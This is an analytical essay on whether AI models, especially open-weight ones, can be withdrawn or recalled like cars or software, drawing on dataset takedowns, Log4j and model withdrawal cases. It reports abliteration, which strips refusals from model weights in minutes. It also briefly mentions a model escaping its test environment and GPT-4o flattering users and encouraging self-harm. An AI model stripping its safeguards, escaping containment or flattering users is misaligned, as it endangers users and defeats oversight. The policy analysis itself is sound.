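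Vehicle and household recalls have public rules about what counts as a defect, what the maker must do and when the case is over. The June order had none that outsiders could read. Its legal basis was export control, and it came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that the administration still hasn't released its framework for advanced models. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies sharing models with other governments.

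The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives Conner's fuller case. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a general launch. Conner thinks OpenAI did this because of a threat. He also thinks presidents could use the same power against companies they dislike. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter.

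A company did hold back a product until officials approved it, which is good evidence of a licensing system in practice, but it doesn't follow that the power shouldn't exist. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to allow it temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic says much the same, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for a clear public process that would bind later administrations. A limited first release does help with recalls, because if a fault turns up during it, only a few dozen organisations lose anything.

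### Where the connection runs out

Remote remedies don't reach units that never connect. After two years, 23,728 cars in the Autopilot recall still had no update, and Tesla fixed only 1,858 in the last quarter it reported. At that pace, fixing the rest would take more than three years. Some of those cars have presumably been scrapped, and others may be in garages without a signal. A phone that is switched off won't receive an update either. The owners most determined to keep a product are also the most likely to disconnect it, and someone who knows that the next update will disable their phone has a good reason to keep it offline.

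Users of a hosted model can't do that, but they can switch to another model. Anthropic's error message named one, its older Opus 4.8. Switching is convenient for someone with a deadline and fairly harmless if the danger was unique to the withdrawn model. If other models have the same dangerous ability, switching one off achieves little. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives this as the reason the June restriction was hard to sustain. Anthropic's tests support the argument for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not for everything Mythos 5 can do, since the company says that model is better at attacking software than any other. A drop to zero in use of the withdrawn model therefore has to be weighed against what its former users can still do with other models.

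Theft would undo a withdrawal more completely, because a stolen copy runs on the thief's own computers, like a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut it off. If someone had copied the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June, the switch-off would have removed the model from hundreds of organisations that wanted to defend their systems and left only the thief with it. Anthropic's records would still show that access had ended for every customer.

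## Which copies of an open-weight model a withdrawal can reach

A developer can't switch off downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because they run on other people's computers. The same is true of stolen copies, but most people who download a model have more reason to cooperate with a withdrawal than a thief does. An airline that uses the model to answer customers' emails has a legal department and a reputation to protect, while someone who keeps the file on a laptop at home may never hear about the withdrawal.

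The copies are in six kinds of place, listed in rough order of how easily a withdrawal can reach them. The last column gives the distribution level in a product recall that each kind of place most resembles.

| Where the copy is | Who knows about it | Holder's reason to comply | Nearest distribution level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own page | The developer | Its own decision, or a regulator's order | Manufacturer |
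| Hosting platforms, including re-uploads and derivatives | The platform, if it can recognise the file | Law, reputation, its own rules | Distributor |
| Cloud companies that run the model for customers | The cloud company | Law, fear of liability | Retailer (a restaurant) |
| Firms that built the model into products | The firm, but often not its customers | Liability, set against the cost of replacement | Consumer, and distributor to its own customers |
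| Private downloads | Usually only the holder | Little | Consumer |
| Peer-to-peer networks and offshore mirrors | Anyone who looks | None | A retailer outside the recall |

### Pages and platforms

Deleting the developer's own page takes minutes, but it only prevents further downloads from that page. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone. That is about 100,000 a day, although some will be repeat downloads by the same users.

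A popular model may have several official sources. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's own websites, Hugging Face, the data science site Kaggle and various partners as sources for the Llama models. To withdraw one, Meta would have to remove it from all of them.

All this assumes that the developer wants to withdraw the model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The American developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, which was too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US government can't make Zhipu delete its own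 page, so an American withdrawal of that model would have to start with the hosting platforms.

Those platforms also hold copies uploaded by other people, many of whom altered the model first. One common alteration is abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The May 2026 NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. A program called Heretic can abliterate a model in a few minutes after the user types two lines of instructions. The 6,000 models come from many different originals, so withdrawing one original would cover only some of them.

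A platform such as Hugging Face has good reasons to comply with a withdrawal, because it is a company with a known address and already has rules about what users may upload. Finding the files is harder. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face. The platform can search for the withdrawn model's name, but uploaders can give their files any name. According to Casper and colleagues, platforms can struggle to find and remove even models that break their existing rules.

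Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told NPR he was working to keep the tool available if platforms start removing abliterated models. Anyone who still had the original weights could then use it to make a new derivative in minutes.

### Clouds and products

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They send requests to a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers, just as they would with a hosted model. In the terms meat regulators use, the cloud company is closest to a restaurant. Diners take nothing home, so removing a product from the kitchen keeps it from every future customer. Seys and colleagues found that restaurants and institutions had the best recovery of contaminated beef.

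Governments can push cloud companies to drop a model without banning it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a draft executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Officials paused the order over market worries, then revived it when new Chinese models came out. A cloud company facing that liability would probably remove the model without being ordered to.

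Cloud companies also rent out machines on which customers load their own copies of a model. The company may know only that it has rented out a machine. To cut off these users, it would have to inspect what customers run, which is far more intrusive than removing a model from the list it offers.

A cloud ban would restrict the use of large models more than small ones. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even after compression to one byte per weight. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $200,000, excluding servers. Compressing the model to half a byte per weight might halve that cost, which most hobbyists still couldn't afford, though a well-funded criminal group could. Most other users would have to rent chips. But a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer,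 so a cloud ban would barely affect anyone who already has the file.

Firms that have built a model into their own products are harder to reach than cloud companies, and the best recent evidence about them comes from the House investigation. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to the Indian news agency IANS's account of the findings, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

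Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A car maker knows who bought each car new, but if Alibaba withdrew Qwen, it would have no sales record showing that Airbnb used it. Airbnb would have to see news of the withdrawal and act on it.

A firm's customers may not know which base model its product uses. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only because an independent developer recognised the base model. If Moonshot had recalled it before then, users of Anysphere's product, Cursor, couldn't have responded, because they didn't know they were using it. But Anysphere could have responded for them, since a firm that replaces the model inside its product completes the recall for all its customers, possibly without their noticing.

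Estimates of how long replacement takes differ. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the House report as warning that removing Chinese models once they take root would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword, however, gives those figures for removing earlier foreign technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same pattern, but they estimate that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, and said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

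An estimate of months is more believable than one of years for a firm that knows which models it runs. Both sides have an interest, since the chairmen want restrictions on Chinese models and DoorDash would rather not look dependent on them. Three companies are also too few to represent American business. Years might still be right for the whole economy, because many firms would first have to find the models in products they bought from someone else, whereas a telephone company could at least see the Huawei equipment on its masts.

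### Private copies and mirrors

Someone who downloads a model to their own computer can run it without an internet connection. The developer can't see what they do with it, can't send it an update, and often doesn't know they have it.

Some of these holders are the people a withdrawal is meant to stop. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker would not have complied with a request to delete the model. Other holders deliberately keep their copies offline. IANS describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no link to the internet.

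Withdrawn files can also remain available to new users. In a peer-to-peer network, people who have a file send pieces of it to others who want it, so there is no central server to clear. A mirror site keeps duplicates of another site's files, possibly in a country whose courts won't enforce the withdrawal. Solaiman and colleagues note that people can also share models through social media links or on USB sticks.

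Mirrored copies are easy to find, since they must be to be useful, but the people who run mirrors have no reason to take them down and may keep them up because someone has tried to remove the model. These operators resemble the liquidators who sold Walmart's recalled dressers, except that they can supply an unlimited number of copies.

### The dispute over irreversibility

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be recalled or contained" once released, and Casper and colleagues say that open weights can spread "quickly and irreversibly". Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. After the update, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no equivalent option for gpt-oss-120b.

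MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the government should be able to ban one that fails a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that bad actors would still need to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that US law reaches both. This answers the usual objection, quoted from the reporter Tony Peng, that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy also argues that ordinary companies wouldn't want to use a model that was available only illicitly. MacCarthy admits that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities and hopes that cooperation with China will help.

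Part of the disagreement is about what "irreversible" means. If it means that nobody can get rid of every copy, Casper and colleagues are right. Even people who favour open weights accept this. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software project Drupal, concedes in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, that a developer "cannot withdraw every copy". But if it means that a withdrawal can't make a model harder to get or reduce its use, the claim is wrong for the developer's page, the platforms, the clouds and most firms. Casper and colleagues themselves say that ending service can make a model much less accessible. "Cannot be contained" is accurate only for private copies and mirrors.

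MacCarthy's argument has a gap at the same two places, Hugging Face and the cloud companies. A person who downloaded the weights before the ban doesn't need Hugging Face, and can run a small model without a cloud company. Anyone who didn't can get the weights from a friend or a mirror. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people ignore the bans. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can copy one for free. Copyright infringement is a closer comparison, but pirated films are still not hard to find.

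The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the two sides are partly worried about different dangers. MacCarthy is concerned about ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse, and cites Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cybersecurity researchers said had escaped from its test environment. Peng's objection is about people who want to do harm.

Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, of which 700,000 go through cloud companies, 250,000 through other firms' products and 50,000 through private computers. A fault leaks confidential data once in every 10,000 requests, or 100 times a day. If a ban stops all use by clouds and firms, and nobody switches to a private copy, the leaks fall by 95% to 5 a day, although every downloaded file may still exist. The same ban does not reduce the danger from a gang that runs the model on its own machines to write malicious software.

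Buytaert proposes a test for the government to apply before it blocks a model's release. One requirement, which works equally well for withdrawals, is that the restriction should meaningfully reduce the danger and not just shift access to another country or distribution channel. A withdrawal easily meets this requirement when the model has a fault that harms ordinary users. When the model is dangerous because criminals can misuse it, whether a withdrawal meets the requirement depends on how many criminals already have the model and whether they can run it without renting machines.

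### European recall powers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows a regulator to seek the withdrawal or recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines both terms much as product regulators do. A withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

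Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. A developer can therefore recall an open-weight model in the legal sense by asking holders to delete it, even if few of them do. The recall definition covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that in the Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so hobbyists' copies seem to fall outside it. Both definitions are also written for AI systems, meaning finished products, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a file of weights alone.

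*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to its guidance, these powers also include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

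A recall would follow long discussions between the Commission's AI Office and the model's provider. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. Before requesting either, the AI Office may open a more formal "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk commits to reducing that risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour.

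Article 93's main weakness for open-weight models is that it applies only to providers. The Commission cannot use it against a platform that hosts a re-upload, or against a company like Airbnb that has built the model into its customer service. The provider would have to persuade them to remove the model or stop using it.

Article 93 also sets no completion target or deadline and doesn't require progress reports, whereas American car makers must file quarterly recall reports with NHTSA. A model provider could delete its page, email the users it knows about and argue that it had done what the Commission requested, even if 95% of copies were still running. The Commission could ask for more when it negotiates binding commitments, which would be the natural place to specify which platforms and customers the provider must contact, and by when.

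### Preparing before release

A developer that starts planning a withdrawal only after it finds a fault has missed most of its chances to reach the copies, because it can't go back and ask early downloaders for their contact details. The preparations below have to be in place before the first download, and most of them make the model somewhat less open.

A developer can gate downloads by requiring people to log in and give their details before they get the weights, which produces a list of people to notify directly. Registered owners of recalled child car seats were much more likely to get a repair than unregistered owners. A gate also requires everyone who downloads from that page to register, unlike a postage-paid card, which owners can choose not to return. But if one person re-uploads the weights elsewhere, others can get them without registering, and the list goes out of date.

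The main drawback of collecting users' data is the loss of privacy. Solaiman and colleagues raise this concern and add that verification isn't always reliable. A dissident who wants to run a model privately has a good reason not to give a name, and verification may not stop someone planning a crime from giving a false one. Some developers also block whole countries, which can keep people there from benefiting and widen the gap in technical skills.

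A voluntary mailing list restricts openness much less, because people can still download the model anonymously. Drupal works similarly. When someone privately reports a security flaw, its security team keeps the flaw quiet while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. But voluntary lists tend to attract few subscribers, as the US government found with its food recall emails.

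Firms can make up for some of this by keeping their own records. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the source, version, licence, location and owner of every model they use, including models they have trained further, and to have a tested plan for replacing them. The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product for its buyers. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot from the start. These measures don't restrict who can have the weights, but they mean extra paperwork for small firms, and some companies would rather not reveal whose model they use.

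In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later if none appear. Özcan and colleagues want a version of this for the most capable models, with more openness as the evidence of safety improves. If a fault turns up during the small-group stage, there are few copies to recover, as with meat held for testing.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to keep control of a released model. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own computers while the developer keeps the rest on its servers and can withdraw the model by switching off its part. The two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could instead make the model run only on particular secure hardware, but many smaller organisations couldn't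 afford that hardware. Encrypting the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has processed works today for models with tens of millions of weights, which are tiny by current standards.

Split, locked and encrypted models aren't really open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so they make sense only as a temporary step. All staged releases delay outside researchers, who may be the most likely to find the fault. The developer also has to choose who gets early access, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that selecting people by expertise can miss useful, unexpected contributions.

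A licence can require holders to stop using the model when the developer withdraws it. This would work best on firms with lawyers, which are the firms most likely to comply anyway, and would have little effect on anyone else. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited it.

Licences can also produce contact lists. According to the House chairmen, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so the developer would know who its biggest users are. Alibaba released its small Qwen2 models under permissive terms and its large ones under stricter terms, so the restrictions roughly cover the models for which a recall is most likely to matter.

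However, a right to withdraw the licence would undermine one of the main reasons to run a model locally, which is that it stays available and doesn't change without warning. A firm that has spent six months building a product around a model won't want the model's developer to be able to cancel the licence, especially for commercial or political reasons. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Firms would find the right easier to accept if it covered only serious safety faults and an outside body decided what counts.

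A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from its contents. If the developer publishes the fingerprints of its weights, platforms and firms can quickly find exact copies under any name. Publishing them would barely reduce openness, but changing a single weight gives the file a different fingerprint, so a search would miss every abliterated or compressed version.

To find derivatives, a developer can build a watermark into the weights, as a distinctive response to certain inputs or as a pattern in the weight values. Researchers have also developed ways to reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, and to test whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues note that designers still struggle to make watermarks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove.

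Even a good test would create work for the platforms. Suppose Hugging Face checks 200,000 models for derivatives of a withdrawn one, and 500 of them are derivatives. A test that catches 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models would flag 475 derivatives and 1,995 unrelated models, so about four in five flagged models would be unrelated. Deleting every flagged model automatically would remove all of those too, so someone would have to check each one by hand or give uploaders a quick way to appeal.

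## What stayed in use after datasets, software and models were withdrawn

Nobody publishes a completion rate for withdrawn AI models. The closest measurements are of datasets for training AI systems and of software libraries (ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs). People copy both for free, and nobody registers the copies. The record on withdrawn models themselves consists of a few individual cases.

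### Two face datasets

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people for training face recognition systems. It had gathered the photographs from the internet without asking, and some of the people included as celebrities were private individuals. DukeMTMC was a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus, and its creators had broken the university's research ethics rules. Both datasets went offline in 2019, after an investigation called MegaPixels drew attention to them.

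Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured what happened next. They listed the derivatives of each dataset, including cleaned-up copies, versions with extra labels and models trained on the images. They then collected the papers that cited the original or a derivative, about 1,400 for each dataset, and read roughly one in five to see whether the data had actually been of use to the researchers. This is what they found after the takedowns:

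| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original still available elsewhere | Yes | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Public repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 (one-in-five sample) | 54 | 73 |

Scaling this up to all the papers gives about 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in a single year. DukeMTMC, whose original had disappeared completely, was used more.

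Derived datasets explain the continued use. The same researchers' earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset. The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains pictures cropped from the videos for testing software that recognises the same person on different cameras, so anyone who had it didn't need the original dataset.

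These counts are minimums. The researchers kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list, and they looked only at published research, so the counts leave out private use by companies. We also can't tell from the counts whether the takedowns reduced use, because nobody knows how many papers would have used the data otherwise. Some of the 2020 papers probably describe experiments run before the datasets went offline.

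Licences didn't prevent reuse either. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution. The licence disappeared when Microsoft took down the website. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the images, and 18 of them offered the models under licences that permit commercial use.

### Why researchers carried on

Many users may not have known that they were supposed to stop. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared how the creators of six criticised datasets had removed them, wholly or in part. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures with offensive labels, publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Microsoft put no explanation on the page for MS-Celeb-1M, though it told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over".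 Less than two months after Microsoft removed the dataset, someone uploaded it to another site.

Withdrawing an original also leaves the status of its derivatives unclear. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of labelled pictures widely used by students and researchers, were drawn from Tiny Images and remain in use. That may well be fine, since CIFAR-10 contains only everyday categories such as cats and lorries. A derivative may or may not inherit the original's fault, but Luccioni and colleagues found that nobody was checking related datasets systematically.

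Deleting a page also removes the best place to put a warning. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends keeping a page for each withdrawn dataset, with a permanent identifier and the reasons for its withdrawal. Similarly, the Papers with Code website marked Tiny Images as retracted. Luccioni and colleagues also want a central list of withdrawn datasets. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) provides sample notices that name the faulty parts of a test and the past results that no longer count.

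Scientific journals have published retraction notices for decades, so their record gives some idea of what notices can achieve. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 in a citation database. Later work had cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after their retraction. One late citation was enough to count, and an author might cite a retracted paper to criticise it. But none of the 24 citations that the study confirmed individually mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. That is too few to generalise from, though it suggests that many authors never see the notice.

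### The face data seven years later

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since 2020, but the evidence is thin. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using it in December 2022 and contrasts them with the 21 that Peng and colleagues found. But Peng and colleagues looked for types of model that people commonly train on the images, whereas the later search relied on the dataset's name and would have missed most projects that used a derivative under another name.

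The MS-Celeb-1M images are still in circulation. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists the dataset as unavailable from its source but adds that people frequently redistribute such datasets online. Two leading computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution authors against using retracted data.

In October 2026, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced a test for software that disguises faces in *How Private is Private?* Two of its four sources were MegaFace and a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million images. The creators of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M had withdrawn both face datasets. The researchers acknowledge the criticism of MS-Celeb-1M. They published a list of file names instead of the pictures, and they expect others to get the images from the original providers. But MegaFace's creators no longer distribute it, so a newcomer would need somebody else's copy. The researchers presumably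 think that their aim of protecting people's privacy justifies using the data.

### A cleaned replacement

Holders have less reason to keep a faulty dataset if they can replace it with a good one. LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images with their captions, was taken down by its developers in December 2023 after a researcher found that some links led to child sexual abuse images. In August 2024, they released a version without the links to such images that researchers had detected, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

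At least one group switched to a filtered release. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took 10,000 captioned pictures from one because the original was no longer available. The switch was easy, since any large set of ordinary pictures would have worked. It's harder to tell whether people who train image models switched. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for attractive pictures, as still widely used for training, but doesn't separate old copies from cleaned ones.

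CommonPool, a list of links similar to LAION-5B, was released a year later and drew on the same archive of web pages. Its developers reported substantial overlap between the two lists, so taking down one did not remove the shared links from the other.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free library that records what a Java program is doing, and programmers have built it into a vast number of products. In December 2021 its maintainers released fixed versions after the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer by getting the program to record a specially written line of text. A firm that updates Log4j loses nothing it wants, unlike a researcher who gives up a dataset. The fix is free, and news coverage of the flaw was heavy.

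Between 4 February and 10 March 2022, 41% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*. The figure comes from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. For 2025, Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) gives 13% of 299.6 million downloads, or about 39 million, while ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* gives 42 million. In the ten countries with the most software developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025).

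This isn't necessarily a better result than the car makers', who leave about 39% of recalled vehicles unrepaired after five quarters. The car figure covers vehicles that people already have, while the Log4j figure covers only new downloads. It leaves out programs that were installed in 2020 and never updated, which are still vulnerable.

Repeat downloads distort the share further. Many firms' build systems, which assemble a program from its parts, download every library again each time they run. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) attributes over 86% of recent Maven Central downloads to the three largest cloud providers, which suggests that much of the traffic is automated. Suppose 90 firms have updated Log4j and download it once a month, while 10 firms haven't and their build systems download it every day. Only 10% of the firms are vulnerable, but vulnerable versions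 make up 77% of the year's downloads (3,650 of 4,730). The download share could equally understate the share of vulnerable firms, if the updated firms download more often. Security researchers and attackers also download old versions to test them.

A count of software in use would avoid this problem, but the available one is too broad. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring software, found that 87% of organisations run software with known, exploitable flaws. A single such flaw in any program is enough to include an organisation in that figure.

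### Why people don't take a free fix

Sonatype blames the continued use of old library versions more on inertia and unclear responsibility than on ignorance. A programmer typically enters each library's version number in a project's settings once. The build system fetches that version every time it rebuilds the program, until someone changes the number. If the program works, nobody has much reason to check the version number.

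Often nobody on the team chose Log4j. The team picks a web framework, the framework depends on another library, and that library depends on Log4j. The team may not know it is there, and those who do know may think the framework's maintainers should deal with it. Security tools don't help much if they produce long lists of warnings that don't include which version to install. Managers also tend to reward new features over maintenance that customers never see.

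Sonatype sells tools for managing this problem, so it has an interest in stressing it. IBM, which sells security services, also reports that many IT staff don't know whether their software contains Log4j, and that some know the danger and ignore it. In one attack it describes, hackers from Iran got in through an unpatched server running VMware Horizon, which had the flaw because it contained Log4j. Cursor's customers similarly didn't know that Cursor contained Moonshot's model.

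The faulty versions of Log4j also stayed available, so the 13% measures how people respond to a fix when nobody withdraws the old product. Removing those versions would have made many builds fail and forced their owners to act, but it would also have broken programs that were in no danger.

### Withdrawn models

Deleting a model's download page breaks programs that fetch the model from it each time they run. The failure gets their owners' attention more reliably than a letter would, although the owners may look for another copy.

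In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan, many of them hateful. Hugging Face didn't need Kilcher's consent to do this. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its own page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway didn't explain why, so it is unclear whether the reason was that the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion had been trained on LAION's pictures. The model was almost two years old and very popular, and other users soon offered copies.

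Withdrawing a model within hours can be too late to stop people using it. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in Asia released WizardLM-2, a language model made by further training one from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. Android Authority reported that the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report that an internal safety board has to approve every model before Microsoft publishes it.

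Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 in those few hours and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, published the following week. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had also begun offering it under a different name. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* shows that the company knew about the withdrawal, ran its own toxicity test and kept offering the model. Cloud companies are among the easiest holders for a government to reach, but Microsoft's withdrawal alone did not get OctoAI to stop.

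Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so OctoAI's decision is a poor guide to how a company would treat a model with a serious known fault. VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that generates long, realistic speech, is a better test because Microsoft withdrew it after people misused it. On 4 September 2025 the company deleted the project's code and the version with 7 billion weights. In a statement that appears on PyPI (2025), a catalogue of Python software, it said that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

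By the end of that day, someone had published a backup of the code and the models. Microsoft reopened the project page the next day without the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* lists smaller versions that the company continued to offer, so it withdrew only part of the product. That may have been a sensible compromise if the misuse depended on the largest model's quality, though anyone determined to misuse that model could get the backup.

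The most recent case is also the worst documented. Microsoft released its Mage-Flow image models on 22 July 2026, according to the project page (Microsoft, 2026), and later removed their download pages. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* does not give a date or reason for the removal. It reports that users began sharing other copies of the models and advising each other to back up the code, which Microsoft had left online.

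These cases probably make the return of copies look more certain than it is, because people write about a withdrawal when they want the model back, not when a developer deletes an obscure model that nobody saved. The cases also show only that copies exist. Peng and colleagues measured continued use of the two face datasets, but nobody seems to have done the same for any of these models, so even a widely reported copy might have a tenth of the original's users or nearly all of them.

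### Holders who knew and holders who didn't

Counts of continued use combine people who never heard about a withdrawal with people who heard and disagreed with it. A 2020 paper that used DukeMTMC-ReID might come from a student who had never heard of the takedown or from a professor who thought the criticism unfair, and Peng and colleagues couldn't tell which from the paper. Counts for Log4j also combine different reasons, since a manager can know about Log4Shell without knowing that it affects the company's payroll program.

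According to their own statements, OctoAI, Wei and colleagues, and the person who backed up VibeVoice all knew about the withdrawals. None of them was a criminal, and each could presumably have given a reason: the company had tested the model itself, the researchers were working on privacy, and people who had built on VibeVoice wanted to keep their projects running. A clearer notice would not have changed what they did, but it might have made a big difference to authors who relied on retracted papers without mentioning the retraction.

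Some dataset creators now plan how to notify holders who wouldn't otherwise know that data has been withdrawn. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of real and faked videos for training software to detect fakes. Its creators will give it only to verified researchers and keep a record of who they are. If someone who appears in the videos withdraws consent, the creators will tell every recipient to delete that person's recordings, which recipients will have agreed by contract to do. The plan hasn't produced any results yet, and a recipient who deletes nothing would be hard to catch.

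*HABIT* (2026) is a public set of videos of people for training robots. Its creators promise to remove a person's videos from every copy they control within fourteen business days, but they warn participants in the consent form that they can't recall copies other people have already downloaded.

Nearly all of this evidence leaves out people who keep a withdrawn product to do harm. Peng and colleagues counted published papers and did not study malicious users. The known model cases depend on people who announced what they were doing, and the Log4j figures don't distinguish attackers' downloads from anyone else's. Someone who saved the largest VibeVoice model to imitate other people's voices would have had no reason to upload it again or write about it.

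## Measuring a withdrawal when copies cost nothing

Researchers could track the two withdrawn face datasets because papers name the data they use. People who run a language model rarely leave such a record, so a developer that withdraws one needs another way to tell whether the withdrawal worked. The assumptions behind a completion rate, the obvious choice, fit cars much better than files.

If a maker recalls N cars and repairs a share c of them, the hazard left on the road is roughly:

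*remaining hazard = N × (1 − c)*

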